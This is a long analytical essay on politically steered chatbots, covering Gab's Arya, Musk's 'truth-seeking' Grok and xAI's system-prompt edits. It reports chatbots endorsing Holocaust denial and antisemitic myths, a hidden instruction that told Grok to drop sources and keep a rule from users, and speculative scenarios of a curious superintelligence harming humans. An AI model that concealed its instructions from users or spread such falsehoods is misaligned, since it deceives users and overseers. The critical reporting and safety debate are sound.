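His defence partly works for the whole menu of characters, since a user could talk to the communist after the Fuentes follower. It doesn't work for Arya, the default assistant, because Gab gave it one fixed position on each subject. Conservatives had accused ChatGPT of claiming neutrality while leaning left, but nobody has shown that OpenAI intended that mismatch, whereas Gab wrote both Arya's claim of neutrality and its fixed positions.

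### Why beliefs in a prompt can be shallow

A system prompt does not change the model itself, so the old answers come back if the operator deletes the prompt. Even with the prompt in place, the model still has everything it learned from histories of the Holocaust and papers on vaccine safety, along with any habits of caution from its earlier training, and all of this works against the instructions. One early user of Arya asked it about transgender people and got a stock disclaimer about being an AI, followed by advice to respect them. A single anecdote is weak evidence, but one would expect such lapses when a prompt conflicts with a model's training.

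A prompt also covers only the subjects its writer thought of. Graham and colleagues, for instance, put five right-leaning economics examples in a prompt, and GPT-4.1's answers on other subjects hardly changed. The underlying model's lean is likely to remain on subjects the prompt doesn't cover. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that when users had revealed nothing about their politics, ChatGPT's answers most resembled those it gave to users with left-leaning opinions.

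Another result in the same paper points the other way. When researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, its answers to eight questions about other subjects changed too. Here ChatGPT was adapting to a user's apparent views rather than adopting views assigned by an operator, so the two cases may differ. Still, a few blunt political statements can evidently affect answers on subjects they don't mention.

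Gab's list might affect answers on other topics more than Graham and colleagues' examples did, because dry economics answers give few clues about the writer's other opinions. Someone who doubts the Holocaust, opposes vaccines and thinks the 2020 election was rigged is a recognisable type, and a model trained on many such people's posts can roughly predict what they would say about immigration. But the model would still be imitating such a person, and its answers could depart from that person's views whenever a question drew more strongly on something else it had learned.

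Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, shows how little superficial conservative changes can affect a chatbot's answers. It relies on Perplexity, a company whose software answers questions from web sources. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative-leaning. Its answers still came out liberal on both axes of the Political Compass, and a Pew Research Center quiz classed it as "outsider left". Truth Social seemed to have changed little besides the sources listed under each answer.

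### What monitors found, and Torba's replies

In January 2024, the character based on a Fuentes follower encouraged Holocaust denial when the Counter Extremism Project questioned it. According to ReadWrite's summary of WIRED's report, most of the 91 characters spread harmful claims, including Holocaust denial and the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. World Jewish Congress' *Antisemitism on Gab* (2025) says only that "a significant portion" did. Neither source gives the number of characters tested or questions asked, so the true share is uncertain.

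The World Jewish Congress published its report, written with Fighting Online Antisemitism, a group whose volunteers monitor social networks, in March 2025, more than a year after the launch. The report found that the Hitler character still denied the Holocaust and presented Hitler as the victim of a conspiracy. Gab's image generator had also produced a picture in response to a request about killing Jews. The volunteers had collected 2,340 antisemitic items on Gab's social network since March 2022, but that count has little bearing on the chatbots.

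Paweł Sawicki, a spokesperson for the Auschwitz Memorial, told WIRED that Gab was contributing to the spread of Holocaust denial. Adam Hadley, who runs the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, warned that such chatbots could radicalise people. The risk is plausible, but none of these reports measured whether talking to a Gab character changed anyone's mind.

Torba called the World Jewish Congress report "bogus", according to Daily Dot's *Gab responds to new report of rampant antisemitism*. He alleged that new accounts had begun posting threats of violence on Gab so that someone could report the threats to Gab's business partners and get the site cut off. He hinted that Israel was behind this but offered no technical evidence. Gab had been blocking visitors from Israel since January 2024. Torba blamed the block on pornographic profiles and propagandists, and the World Jewish Congress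 said it made monitoring harder.

None of this addressed the findings about the chatbots. When Torba defended the chatbots, he tended to cite demand. In early 2024 some people complained that Gab was wasting money on an unfiltered chatbot while charging users to upload media, and he replied that Gab AI was profitable.

### Arya on X

Gab could reach a much larger audience on X, where it opened an account for Gab AI in January 2024. On 12 July 2025, four days after Grok posted praise of Hitler, Gab began inviting people to tag the account in a post for a reply from Arya, as they already could with Grok. According to the Antisemitism Research Center's *MechaHitler and the New Age of Digital Antisemitism* (2025), Torba called Grok's posts "glorious" and "true" and used the episode to promote Gab AI. He also said that "the vast majority of people believe whatever the AI model tells them is true",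 which may explain why he wanted his own model.

Blue Square Alliance Against Hate counted more than 92,000 posts tagging Arya's account in its first few weeks. Arya replied to 62% of them, and the posts drew over 9 million impressions. That is a lot of attention for Gab but little compared with Grok, which people had tagged in 44 million posts since March.

The alliance's tracking of antisemitism, Jewish culture and Israel picked up about a quarter of Arya's posts. That figure counts posts by subject, whether or not they were hateful, and users chose most of the subjects. Gab did encourage users, though, by asking people on X for their favourite conspiracy theory. Some of the replies were clearly antisemitic. The Antisemitism Research Center reports that the account endorsed the medieval lie that Jews murder Christian children and revived a false story about Israeli involvement in the attacks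 of 11 September 2001.

The centre says Gab "trained" the model to deny the Holocaust, but WIRED had published a set of instructions. An outsider cannot tell from the replies on X whether they came from instructions, fine-tuning or both.

Fandom Pulse's *X Bans Gab AI After It Gives Information On Bank Nationalization*, an article sympathetic to Gab, reported that X banned the Gab AI account a few weeks after the Grok episode, following a post about Nazi Germany in 1933. Torba said that Gab had contacted X's support team, and directed people to Gab's own site and its paid version, Gab AI Plus. The article relies on Grok for X's reasons, which Grok gave as "hateful conduct" and misinformation. That answer may have been a guess, since a chatbot does not necessarily have information about why its owner's moderators did something.

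### Testing Torba's claim about the political compass

Blue Square Alliance Against Hate quotes a promotional email, sent after Grok's posts, in which Torba called Arya "the only model to consistently test on the right-wing quadrant" of the political compass. The chart has two right-wing quadrants, so his wording is imprecise. RightWingGPT had already scored on the right in 2023.

Brookings tested the claim in late 2025 by giving the Political Compass and the Pew quiz to seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok and the paid version of Arya. The researchers asked each question three times in new chat windows, insisted on one of the listed options, and entered the most common answer. Arya was the most conservative chatbot on both axes of the Political Compass. The Pew quiz classed it as a "faith and flag conservative", the group furthest to the right. Arya rated Republicans at 70 out of 100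 and Democrats at 20, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass by then, but the Pew quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

So Torba was right about the direction, at least among these seven, but "consistently" is harder to defend. Arya's three replies did not all match on 34 of the 80 questions (42.5%). Random picks from four options would fail to match about 94% of the time, so the answers were far from random, but they were unstable for a model with supposedly firm convictions. Occasionally Arya gave three different replies to the same question. On the Political Compass, which has two ways to agree and two to disagree, those replies would include both agreement and disagreement. Taking the most frequent reply hides such swings, as Brookings acknowledged.

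Brookings attributed Arya's scores to fine-tuning, but its test recorded only answers, and a strongly worded system prompt could have produced the same ones. Arya's spelling is better evidence of fine-tuning. It often garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly" or "ly agreeStrong", and a list of opinions in a prompt would not normally cause such errors. Clumsy fine-tuning might cause them, but so might a badly chosen setting for how randomly the model picks its words.

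A different kind of test gave nearly the opposite result. In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six models about political issues, limiting answers to 30 words, and a reporter judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning positions, 47% contained both, and 3% contained only right-leaning ones. The Post seems to have asked about 30 questions, so that 3% was probably a single answer. For Grok, 33% of answers contained only right-leaning positions. Gab describes Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gab did not respond to the Post.

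Several things could explain the gap. Brookings made Arya pick an option, while the Post let it write a short answer, and earlier researchers had found that other models' politics shifted when they could answer in their own words. Gab may also have changed the underlying model between the two tests. If the Post used a developer interface, Arya's usual instructions may have been missing, and the result would then reflect the underlying model's politics. That would be the clearest evidence so far that most of Arya's conservatism came from Gab's prompt, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

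Gab then ran the Post's questions itself. The blogger deepd1ve, in *A.I. Hall of Horrors*, reports that Gab's promotional page for a new "right-wing" AI set Arya's answers beside the Post's earlier results for other companies' models. The blog, which is sympathetic to Gab, quotes an answer from Arya that defends the Electoral College as a protection against the tyranny of a simple majority and gives no argument for the other side. Gab may well have fixed the problem the Post found, but it could also have adjusted Arya to suit the questions, which the Post had already published.

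## TruthGPT and the claim that Grok seeks truth, not a political side

Whereas Torba offered his users a chatbot that shared their beliefs, Elon Musk has marketed his AI since 2023 as one that pursues the truth. He presented truth-seeking as a remedy for ChatGPT's politics and a way to stop a future AI from wiping out humanity.

### What Musk told Tucker Carlson

Musk cofounded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reports that he called ChatGPT "scary good" in the days after its release. By 17 February 2023 he had posted "What we need is TruthGPT" (quoted in gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*). He explained the idea to Carlson in the interview that Fox News aired on 17 April, a few weeks after joining a call for a six-month pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4.

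Musk said that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, which he called "simply another way of being untruthful", according to NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’*. Gizmodo quotes a blunter version, "training the AI to lie". As a remedy, he proposed a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", according to a Reuters quotation in Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (2023). He argued that this might also be the best path to safety, because an AI that cared about understanding the universe would find humans interesting and be unlikely to kill them, just as humans have chosen not to exterminate chimpanzees.

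Each of these claims could be true without the others. ChatGPT might be biased and TruthGPT might be no better. An AI could be right about all of physics and still be partisan or dangerous.

### From TruthGPT to Grok 4.20

Musk never released a product called TruthGPT. When he announced xAI in July 2023, the company's website gave its goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe", as Dezeen reported. In a talk on Twitter that week he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", according to Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*

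Politics featured even less when xAI unveiled its chatbot that November. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI promised wit, "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. It said it wanted its tools to be useful to "people of all backgrounds and political views". The announcement doesn't contain the words "truth" or "woke", and it warns that Grok can produce false or contradictory information. xAI was promising less than Musk had promised Carlson, since a chatbot that is willing to answer a question may still answer it incorrectly or with bias.

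In February 2026, Musk and xAI again promoted Grok in political terms. Musk released a test version of Grok 4.20, also written 4.2, and the next day posted many screenshots on X comparing it with its rivals. Newsmax quotes his warning that "Grok must win" or an "insufferably woke and sanctimonious AI" would rule everyone. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence, engineered to pursue maximum truth". The spokesperson equated being truthful with being non-woke, as Musk had when speaking to Carlson. That claim is harder to reconcile with the 2023 promise to serve people of all political views, because some of those people hold the views that xAI now called a "mind virus".

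### Whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT to lie

ChatGPT's answers probably leaned left, and OpenAI trained it to be careful about offending people. But lying normally means saying something one believes is false. Musk used roughly that definition in February 2026, when he told the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a politically correct AI "says things that it doesn't believe".

In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, Musk accuses left-wing programmers of training chatbots to lie. Most of the examples that critics collected in 2023 don't fit that accusation. A chatbot that praises Joe Biden in verse but declines to do the same for Donald Trump is treating them unequally without saying anything false, and support for a higher minimum wage isn't a falsehood either. The best example for Musk's side is ChatGPT's misleading claim to have no political orientation. But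 a political lean can also arise by accident, as the experiments on workplace advice showed.

OpenAI told Fox News in 2026 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias. The company measured this itself, apparently on real traffic. Most of that traffic presumably has nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher.

### The questions Musk chose

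A truth-seeking AI makes most sense for questions that evidence can settle, such as the age of the Earth, because it could correct false statements about them. But when a researcher gave five models ten mostly factual claims in 2025, Grok 4 reached the same verdict as its rivals on nine, as Dolan (2025) reported in *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding*.

Most of the screenshots that Musk and other Grok users promoted in 2026 mixed questions of fact with questions of value, which evidence alone can't settle. One showed a question about critical race theory, a body of academic work on how laws and institutions sustain racial inequality.

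| Question | Grok's answer | What evidence can show | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should schools teach critical race theory? | No | What schools teach under that name, and its effects on pupils | What schools are for, and who should decide |
| Is affirmative action racist? | Yes | Who gains and loses places | Whether any use of race is racist, or only uses that keep a group down |
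| Is Donald Trump racist? | No | What he has said and done | What makes a person racist |
| Is "White Pride" OK? | Yes | Who uses the slogan, and for what | Whether anyone can separate it from that use |
| Was Trump right to authorise the 2026 strike on Iran? | Yes | The damage, the deaths and the military effect | Whether the gains justified the deaths and the risk |

An AI with perfect knowledge of the middle column could still give either answer to any of these questions. The screenshots therefore show only that Grok was more willing than its rivals to take a side, or that it took a different one, not that it was more truthful.

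On Iran, Grok answered "yes" and ChatGPT answered "no", while Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude called the matter too nuanced for one word. Katie Miller, a podcast host and former government adviser, used the occasion to suggest that the military should rely on Grok and called truth-seeking its best feature, though ChatGPT had answered just as bluntly.

Musk told Carlson that he also wanted his AI to be ideologically neutral, and neutrality would be a sensible way to correct a slant on questions of value. But a neutral chatbot asked about critical race theory would set out what each side wants from schools instead of giving a flat "no". Musk mocked the other chatbots for giving answers close to that.

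### Is America on stolen land?

Musk called Grok 4.20 "BASED" and said it was the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. He called the others "weak sauce". In his screenshots, Grok answered no, ChatGPT gave yes as the "short answer", and Gemini called the matter complex. Fox News reported that Claude's reply ended in a yes, while Landymore's *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn’t Built on Stolen Land* describes it as calling the question contested and giving both sides.

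Grok qualified its "no". Landymore quotes the opening as "No, the United States is not simply 'on stolen land'", and because of the word "simply", a person who thinks the government stole a third of the country could agree with that sentence. Grok then called the phrase a slogan that oversimplified a long history of treaties, warfare, migration and population collapse. ChatGPT said that much of the land changed hands through conquest, coercion, broken treaties or forced removal. The two answers overlap on the history and differ mainly in their first word.

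Indigenous peoples controlled the land before Europeans arrived, and the United States later acquired it through purchase, treaty, war, expulsion and other means. Historians can often establish from evidence what happened to a particular area, including whether officials used threats to get a treaty signed and whether the government then kept it.

Take the Black Hills of South Dakota. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved them for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there, and Congress took the hills in 1877. The Sioux had themselves displaced other peoples from the area about a century earlier. None of this is in serious dispute, but whether the hills are stolen depends on what makes ownership legitimate:

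- If a government must keep its own treaties, the United States took the hills wrongfully. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that it owed the Sioux compensation.
- If conquest gives a valid title, the Sioux once had one and the United States has one now.
- If land belongs to its earliest known occupants, neither of them has the best claim.

More research on the nineteenth century would not settle which standard to use. People can also disagree about whether a wrong lapses after enough generations and, if it doesn't, what the present owners owe the descendants of the people who lost the land. Someone can believe that the government stole the Black Hills and still oppose giving them back.

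Grok's main argument was that all habitable land has changed hands repeatedly, through conquest, migration, purchase or displacement. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the United States as uniquely guilty, but it doesn't show that the land wasn't stolen. The answer "no" also requires the premise that conquest was legitimate, or that it happened too long ago to matter. Both positions are respectable, but they are judgements about ownership, and a reader who sees only the "no" won't know which of them it rests on.

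Answering a bare "yes" to whether America is built on stolen land has the same defect, because it covers the whole country, including land whose owners sold it willingly, and doesn't give the standard by which the rest counts as stolen. Landymore objects that nobody can reduce the matter to a simple "no", but the article's headline says that America "obviously is" built on stolen land.

Grok's answer was not stable either. When Futurism, the site Landymore writes for, asked Grok the question, it replied that indigenous peoples had originally controlled the land and that many historians and legal scholars say much of it was acquired through theft, coercion or treaty violations. One retry can't show how often Grok's answer changes, and Futurism may have used a different version of Grok or worded the question differently. Still, Musk's screenshot was not a reliable guide to what Grok would tell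 other users.

### When hedging is biased

The best argument for Musk's pitch is that a hedge can mislead as much as a false statement. A chatbot that answers "it's complicated" when asked whether vaccines cause autism creates doubt where the evidence leaves very little. Hedging can also be partisan. If a chatbot condemns a conservative policy outright but calls an equally disputed progressive one nuanced, the pattern favours the left even if each answer is defensible on its own.

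Some harsh critics of Musk accept part of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, agree that the problem that bothers Musk is real. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that companies train chatbots not to offend customers, which produces "mealy-mouthed" AIs and may bias some answers.

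For *Grok 4.20 vs Woke AI*, the anonymous blogger therabbithole84 asked three chatbots whether they would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic athlete, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Grok said it would, while ChatGPT and Gemini hesitated. A chatbot that can't say yes here is being evasive, because people of almost every moral outlook would agree, and Jenner has said she would accept being misgendered to save the world.

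But the same blog shows how easily people can mistake a blunt answer for a true one. It gave Grok credit for saying that genes contribute to racial differences in cognitive ability, a claim that research has not established. The cautious answers were better on this factual question.

Musk's standard also allows for hedging. He told Patel that truth-seeking means starting from axioms that are as close to true as possible and drawing conclusions "with the right probability". If the evidence makes a claim 60% likely, a truthful chatbot has to convey the remaining doubt, which a one-word "yes" would not do.

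A fairer way to test for biased hedging would be to ask each chatbot matched questions with the politics reversed, such as whether Biden is racist as well as whether Trump is, or whether schools should teach a theory popular on the right as well as one popular on the left. A chatbot that hedges on only one question in a pair is applying its standards unevenly, whichever side it favors. Musk's screenshots compared different chatbots on single questions, so they could show that the chatbots differed but not which of them applied its standards evenly.

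### The safety argument from curiosity

Musk's claim about safety concerns what goals might lead a possible future AI, far more intelligent than people, to leave them alive. In July 2023 he said he would prefer not to program morality into it, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained towards one set of values could flip to the opposite set, which is known as the Waluigi effect after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. He thought an AI whose goal was simply to understand the universe would avoid both problems, and would keep humans because they are more interesting than rocks.

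The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He sympathised with Musk's reluctance to impose one culture's values on an AI, but thought the plan could not work and would be dangerous if it did. He pointed out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half the population miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and run simulations of the rest. Even if it let people flourish for a while, it could eventually satisfy its curiosity about them and turn to something else.

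Musk's argument doesn't rule out any of these outcomes, because finding someone interesting is a reason to study them but not necessarily a reason to treat them well. People have protected some chimpanzees, for example, and kept others in laboratories.

Alexander's other objection was that nobody knows how to give an AI a precise goal. Developers reward behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that explores ruined cities and sends probes to Neptune may look curious in the way its makers intended when its actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or its goal might be to find complexity, and random noise is more complex than people by some formal definitions. Such goals might become visible only once the AI was powerful enough to act on them.

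The forum post *Maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that what counts as interesting depends on human values. For example, people are much more curious about what their friends say about each other than about the number of valence electrons in carbon. A developer who wanted an AI to share human curiosity would therefore first have to specify those values, which is the task Musk had turned to curiosity to avoid.

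Making an AI curious also wouldn't solve the Waluigi problem, in which training an AI to have one trait makes it prone to flip to the opposite. Alexander doubted that this effect was common, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and he had never seen it flip to praising Hitler. If the effect were real, a curious AI should be prone to flip too, and would then prefer dull moon dust to cities.

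Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to give true answers does not reliably make it care about truth. They also argue that an AI that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because keeping people happy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths.

Musk's argument and his critics' replies are all thought experiments about a kind of AI that nobody has built, and Alexander's trillion fingers in vats are not a forecast. But Musk offers his argument as a safeguard, so it is enough for his critics to show, as they have, that a curious AI could easily have reasons to harm people.

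### Musk's answers

Musk returned to the argument in his February 2026 interview with Patel, who raised several of these objections. When Patel pointed out that humans are not helping chimpanzees expand, Musk replied that people have at least created protected areas for them. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk answered that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and said he would remind it to do so.

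Patel then asked why an AI wouldn't find robots more interesting. Musk replied that wiping out humanity would increase the number of identical robots only slightly, while destroying everything the AI could learn from watching people develop. This is his best answer, because it gives the AI a reason to preserve something it can't replace. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that an AI which valued variety could make its robots different. Humans would then have to be more interesting than anything else it could create from the same resources, which is much harder than being more interesting than rocks.

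They also discussed whether seeking truth in one field makes an AI trustworthy in others. Musk argued that physics is the best test of an AI's honesty, because a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel observed that Soviet and Nazi scientists had made real discoveries. Musk said that people trapped in such a system needn't believe in it, but those scientists still got the physics right and built weapons for their governments, which supports Patel's point. The test also doesn't apply to politics, because a chatbot's bad answer about affirmative action doesn't cause a physical failure that exposes the error.

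Patel also objected that an AI could understand physics perfectly and still deceive the people checking its work. Musk proposed tools for looking inside a model and tracing a mistake or deception back to the training that caused it. He praised Anthropic's work on this and said xAI was developing such tools too.

Musk also connected safety to political correctness. He told Patel that forcing an AI to lie, or to hold contradictory axioms, could make it "go insane and do terrible things", and cited HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has to hide its mission's purpose from the crew. The concern has some basis, since training a model on one subject can affect its behaviour on others. But right-leaning training also had such side effects in the experiments by Graham and colleagues, so a company that trains a chatbot to be anti-woke runs a similar risk.

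Musk called these outcomes "only probabilities" and said that trying was better than not trying. He also said that humans would not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, so its values would have to protect them. Mowshowitz credited him for admitting this, but quoted Rob Bensinger's alternative, an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.

The same month, former xAI employees told The Verge, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes, that almost nobody at the company worked on safety. Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety" and that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either. Mowshowitz pointed out that both companies do have safety teams.

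In an August 2026 speech, Musk told staff at Cursor, a coding company he had just bought, that humans would not be able to control AI, so his company had to build technology to control it before its rivals did, according to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*. He also admitted that Grok was far behind its competitors. Even if his theory about curiosity were right, it would protect people only from an AI built on it, and by his own account other companies were closer to building the most powerful AI.

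## How xAI steered Grok through training and instructions

Musk marketed Grok as an alternative to ChatGPT's politics, but its answers often contradicted his views. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives immigration and transgender issues as examples. xAI tried to change Grok's politics through the workers who rate its answers and edits to its system prompt. Three of those edits publicly embarrassed the company in 2025.

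### The leanings Grok inherited

xAI trains Grok in much the same way as other companies train their chatbots. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a document on the model's training and safety tests, lists public internet text, data from outside suppliers, users and contractors, and material that xAI generated itself. After this first stage, xAI trains the model further with example answers, human ratings, grades from other models and tasks whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's similar process had produced a chatbot that leaned left, so there was little reason to expect anything different from xAI's.

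A chatbot can lean left without anyone intending it. An OpenAI employee who posts on X as roon suggested in July 2025 that a chatbot's assistant personality draws on the authoritative-sounding parts of the internet, such as Wikipedia and news articles, and that these are left-liberal. The writer Byrne Hobart added that where public opinion moved left while people were writing most of the training text, the left-leaning arguments should be more common and fairly good, since they had won. Both ideas are guesses, though roon's fits the finding that several base models moved left when their makers trained them to follow instructions.

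Grok also learned from models Musk had criticized. In April 2026, during the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted that xAI had to some extent "distilled" OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Distillation means training one model on text written by a stronger one. Rozado did something similar when he had gpt-3.5-turbo write training answers, but he asked for a particular slant. Without such a request, the new model may pick up the stronger model's opinions along with its skills.

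How much of ChatGPT's politics reached Grok this way depends on which answers xAI used. Solutions to maths problems would probably transfer very little of them, though GPT-4.1's shift after training on workplace advice shows that the text needn't be openly political. Some of ChatGPT's influence was probably unavoidable because the web now contains a lot of its writing. Other companies' models sometimes call themselves ChatGPT as a result.

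Rozado had moved a model to the political right for less than $300, so xAI could have done the same. But his model only had to lean right on questionnaires and in a private demo, while xAI wanted one that millions of people could use for everything from coding to arguments on X. roon thought building such a model would take thousands of tasteful answers to sensitive questions, and that a developer who relied on hidden instructions instead would get a model full of contradictions.

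### What xAI told its AI tutors

xAI's AI tutors write and rate answers, so their guidelines could change Grok's politics more deeply than a prompt could. Business Insider reported on these guidelines in 2025. As Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* summarises it, xAI instructed internal reviewers to challenge the chatbot's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes an effort under Musk's direction to remove "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" from Grok's replies.

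OpenAI's guidelines, by contrast, told reviewers not to favour any political group. xAI could defend the difference as a correction. If the model starts out on the left, most of the answers that need challenging will be left-leaning, and a tutor who challenges both sides equally will leave the bias in place. But tutors have no obvious point at which to stop. If they challenge a one-sided answer about socialism but accept an equally one-sided answer about free markets, the model will learn to be sceptical only of left-wing views, even after it has reached the centre.

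The tutors' ratings are also only one of several influences on Grok. It kept contradicting Musk publicly through the first half of 2025, so either the guidelines had a modest effect or the rest of the training outweighed them.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the training data

In June 2025 Musk wrote on X that xAI would use its next model to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, filling gaps and deleting errors, and then train on the result. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. Czopek found many false claims among the replies, including that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

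Screening could have removed those, but the rewriting plan has a more basic problem, because Grok could correct the text only by using what it had learned from that same text. It might still fix a wrong date or a faulty calculation, which other sources contradict. On affirmative action, it would tend to write its existing lean into the new version unless someone at xAI told it what to change, in which case the new corpus would reflect that person's politics.

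There is no sign that xAI carried out this rewrite of human knowledge for Grok 4, which it released on 9 July. In the model card, xAI describes removing duplicates and sorting text for quality and safety, which is ordinary preparation. It also lists "internally generated data", which could include some rewritten text, but it would presumably have mentioned a complete rewrite.

### February 2025: a block on sources about Musk and Trump

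Editing the system prompt was much quicker than retraining. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and within a week users were asking it who spread the most misinformation on X. Some looked at the reasoning it displayed before answering. A user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", and VentureBeat reproduced them.

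Gab had told Arya what to believe, whereas somebody at xAI had left the conclusion to Grok but removed part of the evidence. A user who didn't open Grok's reasoning would have seen an ordinary answer with two likely names missing. The instruction conflicted sharply with Musk's promise of a truth-seeking AI, because it excluded sources for what they concluded rather than for being unreliable.

The block was also leaky. Walls got Grok to criticise both men in spite of it, in a reply full of swearing.

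Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. The reversal evidently worked, because when Fortune (2025) asked Grok the question, it answered that Musk amplified disinformation but was "not the top dog".

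*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), reproduces a post that Babuschkin later deleted. In it, Babuschkin admitted that the employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, which explains more than the employee's previous job does. One person could decide what Grok would tell the public about its owner, and xAI learned of the change from its users. Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

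### May 2025: "white genocide" in replies about baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. For several hours that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that white people there are the target of a genocide, in reply to unrelated questions. When one user asked it to check a baseball pitcher's pay, its answer didn't mention baseball. It also raised the claim when asked about cuts to Medicaid, the American health programme, and the new name of the streaming service HBO Max.

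A line about South Africa remains in the system prompt when someone asks about baseball, and the model must determine whether it is relevant. If the line is an order to address the subject, the model may do so in every conversation. The software engineer Sean Goedecke guesses that an employee told Grok to believe in the genocide and be happy to bring it up, without realising that it would then do so in unrelated conversations.

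The edit seems to have controlled what Grok talked about better than the opinion it gave. In the baseball reply, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and cited a group that reports high murder rates among white farmers. It added that South African courts and officials had called the story "imagined" and attributed farm attacks to general crime. The instruction, whatever it was, did not stop Grok from using what it had learned elsewhere.

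xAI said the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values. The person responsible had got round its review process. xAI didn't name anyone. According to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, the early hour made many people suspect Musk, who often makes similar claims about South Africa, but there is no public evidence that he did it.

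xAI never published the modified prompt either, as Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, point out. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it said was the text, but chatbots often invent such things. The best evidence that this was a prompt edit is xAI's own statement. Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media had reached the same conclusion from how suddenly and crudely the answers changed.

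As a remedy, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompts without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Platformer welcomed the openness but doubted whether xAI would keep it up.

The same week, Grok told a user that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, saying that people can manipulate numbers for political reasons. It later blamed a programming error, but its explanation is weak evidence, for the reason just given. Built In describes Grok as trained to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream narratives. A model that applied this skepticism indiscriminately might well doubt one of the best-documented crimes in history, but nobody has shown that this is what happened.

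### July 2025: politically incorrect claims and "MechaHitler"

By June 2025 Musk was accusing Grok of "parroting legacy media". For instance, Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly.

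Willison quotes two instructions that xAI added over that holiday weekend to the prompt it published on GitHub. In one, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", adding that there was "no need to repeat this to the user". In the other, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

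Users soon noticed a move to the right. Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, Grok said it would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation. When the same user asked about electing more Republicans, Grok replied that this wasn't inherently bad, again citing Heritage. The new prompt may help explain the choice of source. It included a warning about the media but not about think tanks, so Grok could discount a newspaper's opinion and still treat a conservative institute's as evidence.

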